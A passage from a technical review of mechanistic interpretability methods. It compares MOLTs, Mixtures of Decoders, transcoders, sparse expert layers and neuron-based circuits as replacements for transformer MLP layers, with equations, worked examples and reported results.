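$$\hat{J}(x) = \sum_{t\,:\,a_t > 0} U_t\big(a_t V_t + V_t x\,e_t^{\top}\big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the expert's response with its gate held fixed, and the second comes from the change in the gate. Both pass through $U_t$, so an active expert contributes rank at most $r$. Ten active experts of rank 32 allow a rank of up to 320, compared with 10 for ten transcoder features. Unlike a skip map, which is the same for every token, the set of active experts changes from token to token, so the layer's response can also vary along many directions.

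*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 on the same measure for a transcoder trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. At that similarity, even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian would capture only 9% of the squared norm of the MLP's Jacobian. This leaves plenty of room for a better design, at least in that model.

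### Why a map is harder to interpret than a direction

A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, so we can check which next tokens that vector makes more likely. The vector an expert writes depends on its input, so we have to explain both when the expert is active and what it does to that input.

The first part, working out what activates an expert, is about as easy as it is for transcoder features. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the text that activated each expert. They found experts for particular tokens in early layers and experts for more abstract properties of the context in later layers. Many high-rank experts were also understandable, including one that was active on full stops and another on Spanish text.

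To find out what the experts do, the group first trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after the MOLT. For a feature $i$ before it and a feature $j$ after it, the strength of their connection through expert $t$ is

$$e_j \cdot U_t V_t d_i.$$

With 100,000 features on each side, this gives 10 billion numbers for every expert. The group found even the strongest pairs hard to interpret. It suspects the cause is interference, which also makes the raw weights between transcoder features hard to read.

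#### Experts as labels on edges

Attribution graphs reduce the problem to the features that are active on one prompt. The nodes of the graph are SAE features, and each edge carries a label that lists the experts through which the influence passed. If we hold the gates at their values on the prompt, expert $t$ contributes

$$z_i\,a_t\,(e_j \cdot U_t V_t d_i)$$

to the edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$. For example, if feature $i$ has an activation of 2, the gate is 0.5 and the connection strength is 3, the expert adds 3 to the edge. Lindsey and colleagues compare experts to attention heads, which also carry influence between features. As with fixed attention weights, this calculation takes the gates as given and doesn't explain what opened them.

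In these graphs, the group found some experts that performed understandable computations, but many edges passed through experts for common words such as "is" or "Assistant", and the role of these experts was unclear. Other experts seemed redundant. In one case, a feature for France activated a feature for Paris through an expert that was also active on France. The expert's gate adds no information beyond the first feature, and a transcoder would need only one feature for the same step, one that responds to France and writes Paris.

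A better case would be an expert that maps countries to their capitals, with a gate that opens when the text requires a capital city. If the representations of 50 countries lay in a ten-dimensional space and a linear map took each to its capital, one expert of rank ten could cover them all. A transcoder might need 50 features, one for each country, and would have none for a country it had not learned.

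Combinations like this could also explain part of what SAEs miss. The group points out that we can write an SAE's error at one layer as a sum of terms, each pairing a feature from the previous layer with an expert. A concept might be too rare to have its own SAE feature but still be the product of a common feature and a common expert. The group had not yet tested this idea.

### Follow-up work

Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and often incomplete, and they don't claim that MOLTs are always preferable to transcoders. MOLT graphs are also more cumbersome to read. At about the same time, Oldfield and colleagues separately developed a similar design called the Mixture of Decoders, which uses full-rank maps that share weights. In a later joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the MOLT-based graphs on an open model, and listed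 the advantages and disadvantages of MOLTs as an open question.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a related idea on the original neurons of Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct the resulting output. This brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained much higher. They then added a skip map, and next gave each neuron a rank-one map that acts only when the neuron is active. These additions reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence.

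The rank-one maps resemble the smallest possible MOLT experts, so some of MOLT's error reduction on Haiku may come from fitting parts of the MLP's output that hardly affect the model's predictions. But the test used neurons where MOLT uses learned gates, and its maps had rank one rather than 32 to 512. Paulo's group also found that a skip map did reduce the loss when it was trained together with learned features.

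## How does a Mixture of Decoders keep the hidden units dense?

Oldfield and colleagues' Mixture of Decoders (MxD) keeps the hidden layer dense and makes only the decoder sparse. It first computes as many hidden units as the original MLP, in the same form, and almost all of them are active on every token. A gate then selects $K$ linear maps out of tens of thousands, and these turn the hidden units into the output. A MOLT, by contrast, has no dense hidden layer, because each of its experts applies a linear map directly to the input $x$.

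In a Mixture of Decoders, $K$ limits the number of active maps, not active units, so nothing pushes the hidden units towards zero. Unlike a transcoder's units, they can use GELU or SwiGLU without a threshold.

### One decoder, rescaled for each expert

For an original layer with GELU neurons, an MxD computes

$$z = \mathrm{GELU}(E^{\top}x), \qquad a = \mathrm{TopK}(G^{\top}x), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_n a_n\,W_n^{\top}z.$$

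The vector $z$ holds the dense hidden units. The gate $G$ takes one dot product with $x$ for each expert, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest as the coefficients $a_n$. The matrix $W_n$ is expert $n$'s decoder. If the original layer is gated, the MxD computes $z$ as a gated layer would, and the other two steps stay the same.

Learning tens of thousands of separate decoders would take far too many weights. In an MxD, all the experts therefore share one decoder $D$, and expert $n$ adds only a vector $c_n$ with one entry for each output coordinate:

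$$W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n).$$

The diagonal matrix $\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$ has the entries of $c_n$ on its diagonal. Multiplying $D$ by it rescales each column of $D$, which corresponds to one output coordinate. Hidden unit $h$ therefore writes $c_n \odot d_h$ through expert $n$ instead of $d_h$.

Because of this form, the sum over experts separates from the sum over hidden units:

$$\sum_n \sum_h a_n z_h\,(c_n \odot d_h) = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot \Big(\sum_h z_h d_h\Big) = (C^{\top}a) \odot (D^{\top}z).$$

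The rows of $C$ are the vectors $c_n$. The factor $D^{\top}z$ is the output of an ordinary dense MLP, and each entry of $C^{\top}a$ rescales the matching coordinate of that output on this token.

For example, take two hidden units with $z = (2, -1)$, decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (1, 2)$, and two active experts with $c_1 = (1, 1)$, $c_2 = (3, 0.5)$ and $a = (1, 0.5)$. The short way to the output is

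$$D^{\top}z = 2(1,0) - (1,2) = (1,-2), \qquad C^{\top}a = (1,1) + 0.5\,(3,0.5) = (2.5,\,1.25),$$

and multiplying these coordinate by coordinate gives $(2.5, -2.5)$.

We can also work through the experts one at a time. Their decoders are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first expert turns $z$ into $(1, -2)$ and the second turns it into $(3, -1)$. Weighted by 1 and 0.5, these outputs again add up to $(2.5, -2.5)$. The short way doesn't require building the experts' matrices, so the layer is practical even with a very large number of experts.

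### Every expert has the rank of the shared decoder

Oldfield and colleagues proved that if $c_n$ has no zero entries, then $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$. Multiplying a matrix by another can't raise its rank, so the rank of $W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$ is at most that of $D$. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, we can divide each column of $W_n$ by the corresponding entry to recover $D = W_n\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)^{-1}$. By the same rule, the rank of $D$ is at most that of $W_n$, so the two ranks are equal.

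In the example, $D$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ all have rank 2. If $c_2$ were $(3, 0)$, the second column of $W_2$ would be zero, so the rank of $W_2$ would fall to 1.

In the smallest GPT-2, a single expert can thus write in up to 768 independent directions, whereas a transcoder feature writes in one. The measured ranks of 2,000 trained experts in each of four models averaged 99% of the maximum. But all of these experts share one $D$, so this is mainly evidence that $D$ has nearly full rank.

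The design also lifts the limit on how the layer responds to small changes in its input. Let $m = D^{\top}z$ be the output of the dense part and $s = C^{\top}a$ the scaling. As long as the same set $A$ of experts stays active, the Jacobian is

$$\hat{J}(x) = \mathrm{diag}(s)\,J_m(x) + \sum_{n \in A} (c_n \odot m)\,g_n^{\top},$$

where $J_m$ is the Jacobian of the dense part and $g_n$ is expert $n$'s gate vector. The sum over experts has rank at most $K$, as in a transcoder. The first term can have full rank even when only one expert is active. The high rank therefore comes from the dense hidden units, and adding experts isn't necessary for it. Oldfield's group compared outputs but not Jacobians, so we don't know how closely an MxD's response to changed inputs matches the original layer's.

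#### Full rank is not full freedom

An expert for Llama 3.2 3B has a matrix with 25 million entries, but only 3,072 numbers distinguish it from the other experts. The expert can strengthen, weaken or reverse a coordinate of $m$, but it can't move a value from one coordinate to another. For example, an expert that swaps two coordinates would need $c_n = (-2, -0.5)$ to turn $(1, -2)$ into $(-2, 1)$. But the same expert then turns $(2, 1)$ into $(-4, -0.5)$ instead of $(1, 2)$.

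The restriction also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what the original model computes if we adjust its matrices to match, but it would change what an MxD's experts can do, because each expert rescales individual coordinates. An operation that one expert can perform under one choice of axes might be impossible for any single expert under another.

### How 86,015 experts fit into 604 million weights

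The MxD for Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 input and output coordinates, 8,192 hidden units and 86,015 experts. Separate decoders would need $86{,}015 \times 8{,}192 \times 3{,}072$ weights, or about 2.16 trillion, which is several hundred times as many as the whole language model has. The shared form needs 604 million:

| Part | Dimensions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two encoder matrices for the gated hidden units | 2 × 3,072 × 8,192 | 50.3 million |
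| Shared decoder $D$ | 8,192 × 3,072 | 25.2 million |
| Expert vectors $C$ | 86,015 × 3,072 | 264.2 million |
| Gate $G$ | 3,072 × 86,015 | 264.2 million |
| Total | | 604.0 million |

Each expert adds one gate vector and one scaling vector, which together have 6,144 weights. A transcoder feature also has 6,144 weights, because its encoder and decoder vectors have the same lengths as those two. A transcoder with 604 million weights therefore has 98,304 features. An MxD of the same size has about 12,300 fewer experts than that, because its dense part uses 75.5 million weights, as many as the MLP layer it approximates.

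The experts could instead rescale the hidden units, with $W_n = \mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D$. Oldfield and colleagues point out that an earlier method for fine-tuning language models does this. Experts could then differ in which neurons they use, which seems closer to how we would like to divide up a layer. But each $c_n$ would need an entry for every hidden unit. In the smallest GPT-2, an expert and its gate vector would take 3,840 weights instead of 1,536, so a layer with the same total number of weights would have far fewer experts.

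The gate makes an MxD slower than the original layer. In Llama, scoring all the experts on one token takes 264 million multiplications, while the whole original MLP takes about 75 million. This is a drawback because an MxD is meant to replace the MLP during normal use. Oldfield's group suggests arranging the experts in a hierarchy so that the gate has fewer to score.

### A gated layer is already a mixture of rank-one experts

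An MxD's output, $(C^{\top}a) \odot (D^{\top}z)$, has the same form as a gated layer's hidden units, $\psi(E_{\mathrm{GLU}}^{\ast\top}x) \odot (E^{\ast\top}x)$. The two match if $a$ is the vector of gate values, $C$ is the identity matrix, $D = E^{\ast}$, and $z = x$.

Expert $n$'s matrix is then $E^{\ast}\,\mathrm{diag}(i_n)$, where $i_n$ has a 1 in position $n$ and zeros everywhere else. This keeps column $n$ of the encoder and sets all the other columns to zero, so the matrix has rank at most 1. The encoder of a gated layer is therefore a mixture of rank-one experts. The lemma about equal ranks doesn't apply, because $i_n$ is almost entirely zeros.

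Suppose the encoder has the columns $(1, 2)$ and $(3, -1)$, and $x = (1, 1)$. The two readings are 3 and 2. If the gate values are 0.5 and 2, the hidden units are $(1.5, 4)$, and we can write them as

$$0.5\,(3, 0) + 2\,(0, 2).$$

Each expert supplies one hidden unit and nothing else.

Oldfield and colleagues describe two changes that turn this into a mixture of full-rank experts. They learn $C$ instead of fixing it at the identity, so that each gate value affects every output coordinate, and they make the gate values sparse and non-negative. Sparsity alone would ruin the layer's accuracy, since each inactive gate would delete a hidden unit. With a learned $C$, an inactive gate removes only one adjustment to the whole output.

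The result also helps explain why an MxD can imitate a gated layer directly. Its hidden units contain the products $\psi(g_h \cdot x)(e_h \cdot x)$, so it doesn't have to build them from ReLU features.

### How closely do MxDs fit the original layers?

Oldfield's group trained MxDs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion) and Llama 3.2 3B. The MxDs used GELU units for the first three models and SwiGLU units for Llama, and had as many weights as the plain transcoders. Every sparse layer used TopK and trained on 480 million tokens of web text. The group trained 60 sparse layers for the main experiments and 48 more to test a different MLP layer in each model. If the three designs had equal shares of these 108 layers, 36 were MxDs.

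Replacing an MLP layer with an MxD raised the cross-entropy less than replacing it with either kind of transcoder, at every $K$ and in every model. The difference was greatest at small $K$, where the MxDs' reconstruction error was as little as a tenth of the plain transcoders'. Skip transcoders did worse than MxDs even though they had more weights (614 million against 604 million for Llama).

MxDs thus improved both the reconstruction and the model's predictions, unlike the skip map and rank-one maps that Shabalin and Piotrowski added to Gemma's neurons.

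The researchers also compared the text that the models wrote with and without the replaced layer. They gave GPT-2 and Pythia-410M the first four words of 512 passages and let each model write 32 more tokens. This is a harsh test, because one different word usually changes everything that follows. The MxDs preserved the original continuation much more often than the transcoders did. In the continuations printed for the first eight prompts, Pythia's opening words matched the original in seven cases with an MxD and in three with a plain transcoder. For GPT-2, the figures were four and none.

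All of these tests replaced one layer at a time. MxDs might also do better than transcoders at replacing every MLP at once, because they pass smaller errors to later layers, but Oldfield and colleagues did not test this.

#### The activation function matters a lot

The group also trained MxDs with different encoders, keeping $K$ at 32. On the three models with GELU layers, replacing the MxD's GELU units with ReLU units raised the error by up to a factor of two. On Llama, an MxD with SwiGLU units had an error almost ten times lower than one with plain GELU or ReLU units.

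These results support the argument that a sparse layer works better with the same kind of hidden units as the original. But every version in the comparison had dense hidden units, and even the ReLU versions had no limit on how many could be active. The experiment therefore measures how much the wrong activation function worsens performance, but doesn't test how much sparse hidden units limit a transcoder.

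Another experiment replaced TopK with an L1 penalty. TopK gave lower loss at the same sparsity, for MxDs and transcoders alike.

#### Experts of lower rank

To test whether full rank matters, Oldfield's group compared MxDs with an earlier design, the μMoE, which has experts of limited rank. With a dense hidden layer $z$ and a sparse gate $a$ as before, we can write its output as

$$\hat{y} = P\,\big[(\tilde{C}^{\top}a) \odot (\tilde{D}^{\top}z)\big],$$

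where the vector in square brackets has $R$ coordinates and $P$ is a linear map from these to the output. Each expert's rank is then at most $R$. An MxD is the special case in which $R$ equals the number of output coordinates and $P$ is the identity.

The experiment varied $R$ and adjusted the number of experts to keep the total number of weights constant. The μMoEs did well when $R$ was close to the full output dimension and clearly worse when it was smaller, so full rank helps. But even the low-rank versions preserved the model's predictions far better than transcoders did. Since μMoEs and Mixtures of Decoders both have dense hidden units, most of their advantage over transcoders probably comes from those units and not from the rank of the experts.

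### Are the experts interpretable?

The gains in accuracy were large and consistent. The interpretability scores, by contrast, were only about as good as those of transcoders.

The main test was sparse probing, which checks whether a single unit can predict a known property of the text. Oldfield's group used 24 classification tasks on whole passages, covering news topics, programming languages, review sentiment, European languages and the professions in short biographies. Another ten tasks used people's surnames to predict their occupation, gender or whether they were alive. For each task, the group:

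1. found the 100 features or experts whose average values differed most between passages with and without the property;
2. trained a simple classifier on each of them separately;
3. reported the best F1 score on new text.

MxDs scored about as well as transcoders on the passages and slightly worse on the surnames. They did better than TopK SAEs at recognising news topics.

This test is weaker evidence about the experts than it may seem. It used each expert's gate value before TopK, which is a single dot product with $x$. A transcoder feature has the same kind of pre-activation, so we should expect similar scores. The scores measure whether some gate responds to a concept, but changing the expert's decoder wouldn't affect them. They also come from the best unit out of 100, so they don't show how interpretable a typical one is.

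#### Steering with an expert

The second test did involve what the experts write. For a transcoder, the researchers added $100\,d_n$ to the MLP's output. For an MxD, they added

$$100\,W_n^{\top}z = 100\,(c_n \odot m).$$

They did this with the first 100 units in each sparse layer, generating ten continuations of "Let's talk about" for each unit. Two language models rated how much the ten texts shared a theme or style, and how grammatical they were. MxDs and transcoders scored similarly on both measures, with a similar trade-off between consistency and grammar.

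Many experts therefore affect the model's output in a recognisable way. But an MxD expert, like a MOLT expert, has no fixed output vector. If a coordinate of $m$ changes sign between two tokens, the expert pushes that coordinate in opposite directions.

Oldfield and colleagues also show examples of text that activates individual experts. Some experts responded to punctuation, names or months, and one responded to online role-playing games. Very few experts were dead, which the researchers attribute to a low learning rate.

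### How much of the work does the dense part do?

An MxD contains a complete dense MLP of the original size. From the equations, we can infer that this part could do almost all the work without the experts:

1. Copy the original encoder and decoder, so that $m = y$.
2. Give one expert the scaling vector $c_1 = (1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and a gate value of 1 on every token. This is possible if the gate has a bias, and nearly possible if some dot product with $x$ hardly varies between tokens.
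3. Make the entries of every other $c_n$ tiny but not zero.

The output is then almost exactly $y$ for any $K$, as long as the first expert is always selected. Every expert has the same rank as $D$, as the lemma requires. The other gates could respond to news topics or programming languages and score well in the probing tests, even though their experts contribute almost nothing to the output. The layer would be accurate and have a sparse, readable gate, but it would explain nothing, because the original neurons would still be doing the computation.

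A transcoder can't do this because its whole output, apart from one fixed vector, comes from the active features. A low error therefore means that those features account for the output. We can't tell from an MxD's error how much of its output the selected experts explain.

A comparison at equal $K$ therefore favours the MxD. In Llama with $K = 32$, a transcoder uses 32 decoder vectors on each token, or about 98,000 weights. An MxD uses 32 scaling vectors of the same length plus all of $D$, for a total of about 25 million weights.

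Trained MxDs aren't as extreme as the constructed one. If their experts had tiny scaling vectors, adding 100 times an expert's output would have had almost no effect in the steering test. But several of the results suggest that the dense part contributes a lot:

- The MxDs preserved the model's predictions about equally well at every $K$. If the experts did most of the work, we would expect fewer of them to do noticeably worse.
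- The error depended strongly on the activation function, which affects only the dense part.
- Low-rank mixtures with dense hidden units also beat transcoders by a wide margin.

None of these settles the matter. The loss might hardly depend on $K$ because even a few experts are enough, for instance.

#### The shared expert

Oldfield's group found that trained MxDs develop an expert that is active on every token. In their example prompt, the same expert had the largest coefficient throughout. They see this as an advantage, because if one expert performs a transformation that all tokens need, the other $K - 1$ can specialise in what is particular to each token. Many large models now include such a shared expert by design. The group also compares it to the skip transcoder's extra map, which is linear in $x$, whereas the shared expert applies a full nonlinear MLP.

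The shared expert isn't necessary for low error. Using a random number of active experts at each training step, between 16 and 48 instead of always 32, largely removed the shared expert and left the training error about the same on both GPT-2 and Pythia-410M.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which a single expert copies the MLP. It doesn't rule out a more general version, because the output depends on the combined scaling $C^{\top}a$. For example, if half of the experts have scaling vectors near $(1.1, 0.9)$, the other half have vectors near $(0.9, 1.1)$, and the coefficients on each token add up to 1, then each entry of the combined scaling always lies between about 0.9 and 1.1. Even though no expert is active on every token, the output is always within about 10% of the dense part's output.

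A direct test would be to replace $C^{\top}a$ with its average over many tokens and see how much the error rises. If the error rose only slightly, the experts would be making small corrections to an unexplained MLP. We could also train an MxD with a much smaller hidden layer, so that its output had to depend more on the experts. The MxD ablations changed the encoder's activation function and the sparsity constraint, but not the size of the dense part.

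### Sparse experts with a small dense part

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, ran a related experiment that does limit the dense part. He trained small layers to imitate the middle MLP layer of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma 3 270M. Some were ordinary dense MLPs with fewer neurons. Others had 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts and a small shared MLP that was always active. He counted the active neurons in both the experts and the shared MLP, so the dense part had no unfair advantage.

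The layers with sparse experts explained more of the output's variance than a dense MLP with the same number of active neurons. In some cases on Pythia-410M and Gemma, they matched a dense MLP with eight times as many active neurons.

The shared dense MLP also helped. With 256 active neurons on Pythia-70M, the unexplained variance was 2.97% when all of them were in sparse experts, 2.50% when 64 were in the shared MLP, and 2.28% when 128 were. This is surprising because single-neuron experts that are always active could reproduce a shared MLP. Boix-Adsera thinks the shared MLP probably makes training easier.

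These results make it more plausible that an MxD's experts find real structure, but they don't show how much the MxD relies on its experts. Boix-Adsera's shared MLP was too small to imitate the layer by itself, whereas an MxD's dense part is as large as the original layer.

He also repeated the experiment with random inputs drawn from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. On these inputs, the sparse experts had no significant advantage. The layer being imitated was the same, so the advantage must depend on something in the real inputs beyond their averages and correlations.

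#### When can a few experts be enough?

Two theorems in the same paper suggest what that is. Boix-Adsera considered the function $y = x$ with normally distributed inputs spread equally in all directions, and proved that a sparse mixture can't imitate it well if fewer than half as many neurons are active as $x$ has coordinates, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is exponentially large. Wherever the same experts are active, the output depends on $x$ only through their few active neurons, so the layer loses any information those neurons don't capture. More combinations would divide the inputs into smaller regions, but with so many dimensions, a realistic number can't make the regions small enough.

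The result is different if every input combines a few directions from a fixed list of nearly orthogonal ones. Each direction can then have its own single-neuron expert, and a mixture can closely approximate any linear function. In the simplest case, every input has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A single active expert can reproduce such an input exactly, while a dense MLP needs as many neurons as there are coordinates. Another theorem covers some nonlinear functions, if the interactions between directions are simple enough.

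The same idea of sparse concepts motivates SAEs. The control experiment supports it, but real inputs could also differ from normally distributed ones in other ways.

When Boix-Adsera computed the gate in two steps, through a vector with only 128 or 256 coordinates, the layers usually became more accurate. The same method could be useful for MxDs. With 256 coordinates, the gate for Llama's 86,015 experts would need 23 million weights instead of 264 million.

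### MxDs, MOLTs and circuit analysis

No independent group seems to have published a test of MxDs yet. *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity* (Chrysos, 2026), a talk abstract by one of the developers, repeats the results for the same 108 layers and adds no new experiments.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the design with their own MOLT without running an experiment. They suspect that MOLT's low-rank experts are more likely to learn narrow, interpretable operations, but say they aren't yet confident which approach is better.

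The equations also suggest that an MxD would be harder to use in attribution graphs than a MOLT. With its gates held fixed, a MOLT is linear in $x$. An MxD with fixed gates outputs $s \odot D^{\top}z$, where $s$ is constant but $z$ still depends on $x$ through thousands of GELU or gated units. Tracing the influence of one feature on another would therefore run into the same difficulty that led researchers from SAEs to transcoders.

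Some evidence from other models suggests that experts can be good units to describe. Many large language models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, where each expert is a small MLP with its own weights and a gate selects a few experts for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) automatically generated labels for the experts in several layers of three such models. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and scores were generally higher in models that used a smaller share of their experts per token. In the sparsest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, scores often exceeded 0.9.

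An MxD with $K = 32$ is far sparser, since it uses less than 0.04% of Llama's 86,015 experts. But switching off an MxD expert only changes how the layer rescales an output that the dense part has already computed, whereas an expert in Qwen3 is a separate network, so switching it off removes everything it computes.

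## Are learned units needed, or do the MLP's own neurons suffice?

Every design so far trains new units or maps to imitate an MLP layer. We could instead describe the layer with its own neurons, which need no training and reproduce its output exactly if we keep all of them. Researchers moved away from neurons because almost all of them are active on every token and many respond to unrelated things. Both problems may be smaller if we consider only each neuron's strongest activations.

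### Turning a gated layer into a sparse one

Shabalin and Piotrowski make a gated layer sparse without training anything:

1. Split each neuron into two units, one for each sign. The positive unit writes along $d_h$ and the negative unit writes along $-d_h$.
2. On each token, keep the $K$ units with the largest activations and set the others to zero. A $K$ of about 50 works well.
3. Treat $e_h + g_h$ as the encoder vector of the positive unit and $e_h - g_h$ as that of the negative unit.

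Only one unit of each pair can be active at a time, so the second step keeps the $K$ neurons with the largest absolute activations. Here are four SwiGLU neurons with $K = 2$:

| $e_h \cdot x$ | $g_h \cdot x$ | Activation | What the neuron writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.28 | $5.28\,d_h$, through its positive unit |
| −3 | 2 | −5.28 | $-5.28\,d_h$, through its negative unit |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | nothing |
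| 2 | −1 | −0.54 | nothing |

A fixed $K$ is more practical than a fixed cutoff because activations differ in size between layers. In Qwen 3 models, the smallest activation kept is about ten times as large in late layers as in early ones.

The third step needs a justification, since a gated neuron takes two readings of its input, $u = e_h \cdot x$ and $v = g_h \cdot x$. Its activation is $\psi(v)\,u$, which changes fastest in the direction

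$$\nabla_x\,[\psi(v)\,u] = \psi(v)\,e_h + \psi'(v)\,u\,g_h.$$

When $v$ is large and positive, GELU and SiLU return nearly $v$ and have a slope of nearly 1, so the direction is approximately $v\,e_h + u\,g_h$. This is a multiple of $e_h + g_h$ if $u = v$ and of $e_h - g_h$ if $u = -v$.

The approximation therefore requires an open gate and two readings of similar size. If $e_h$ and $g_h$ are orthogonal and equally long, the true direction has a cosine of 0.96 with $e_h + g_h$ when $v = 2$ and $u = 3$. When $v = 1$ and $u = 8$, the cosine falls to 0.77, and the neuron responds almost entirely to changes along $g_h$.

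In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two vectors are nearly orthogonal and that strong activations usually come with a positive gate reading. The directions for 300 neurons in three layers, averaged over strong activations, roughly matched the prediction. Weak activations don't meet the conditions, so a neuron has a single read direction only when it is strongly active.

With one read direction per unit, we can again calculate a fixed weight between two units, such as $d_i \cdot (e_j + g_j)$. This weight is only a guide to their interaction, because the later neuron still multiplies two readings. $K$ active neurons also still give a Jacobian of rank at most $K$, which limits the layer's response to small changes.

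### Thresholded neurons on SAE benchmarks

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, by Mengyu Ye and three colleagues, treats each neuron as a feature and evaluates it with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The paper covers five models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. One version of the method keeps all the neurons, and another keeps only the ten most active on each token. The paper compares both with published SAEs and transcoders, and with a model with random weights.

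The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption measures how many features it takes to cover one simple concept, such as words that start with "S", so a low score is better. Probing measures how well the features predict known properties of a text.

| Units | Variance explained | Absorption | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.087 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.025 | 0.854 |
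| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.16 | 0.000 | 0.768 |
| Model with random weights | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.798 |

The neurons score almost as well as the learned features at probing and better on absorption. But the random model scores higher at probing than the ten most active neurons, including on Llama 3.1 8B (0.837 to 0.832), and its absorption is also close to zero. These two tests are therefore poor measures of what the model learned, and a near tie on them is weak evidence that neurons are as good as SAE features.

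Ye's group also had people examine neurons and SAE features, and they found meaningful concepts about as easily in both. Most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the original layer. The group suggests that transcoders may be creating new features instead of translating the layer's own. The lack of similar neurons alone doesn't show that, because researchers train transcoders to find units that differ from the neurons.

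### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can be strongly active but have little effect on the prediction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore selected neurons by their effect on the output. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is", and they measured the difference between the two scores.

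They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. First they set every neuron except the selected ones to its average activation, which should leave the score difference unchanged. Then they set only the selected neurons to their averages, which should remove the difference.

#### How to rank the neurons

Earlier studies often scored neurons with integrated gradients, which moves a neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and averages the slope of the output over those steps. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed and treats SiLU as multiplication by a constant. A neuron's score is its activation, or the difference in its activation between the paired sentences, times the resulting slope.

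RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two values. In a product $uv$, each factor times its slope is $uv$, so without the halving the two scores would add up to twice the product.

#### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 of the model's nearly 459,000 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Circuits of SAE features had to be about as large, so the features had no clear advantage.

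Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output $y$ as neurons. Circuits built from the hidden activations $z^{\ast}$ were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those coordinates. This makes sense because the coordinates of $y$, unlike the hidden units, have no special status.

However, the test doesn't show that the other neurons are unnecessary. They stay at their average activations and keep contributing to the output, whereas a transcoder replaces all of them with a few features and one fixed vector. The circuits are also hard to read once we include the connections. In an experiment that started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, preserving just over 80% of the effect required about 100,000 edges.

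#### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated an experiment that Anthropic had done with cross-layer transcoders. They asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way.

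Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Single neurons can therefore have recognisable roles in a chain of reasoning. But the group chose the 23 neurons by hand, leaving 234 out of the explanation. It also acknowledges that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

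### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features in a good transcoder copy single neurons, which we would not expect if neurons were poor units. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same sign-split neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 20,480 sign-split neurons per layer, a random vector's highest cosine with any of them would be only about 0.08.

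They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The figures below come from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and use a cutoff of 0.6.

| Model | Neuron features, share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
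| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for most activations, because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size, partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the Gemma transcoders all have 262,000 features.

The results vary more with a cutoff of 0.7. Averaged over the second half of each model, neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activations, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. They are much rarer in early layers. Even 0.7 is lenient for the encoder, since a feature that reads only $g_h$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $e_h + g_h$ if $e_h$ and $g_h$ are orthogonal and equally long.

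#### Which features respond as the MLP does?

Shabalin and Piotrowski split the transcoder's Jacobian at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B into the part from neuron features and the part from all other features, to find which accounts for its cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the others scored about 0.05. In the later layers of the Gemma models, keeping only the most active neurons gave a higher cosine similarity than the whole transcoder, usually by 0.1 to 0.2.

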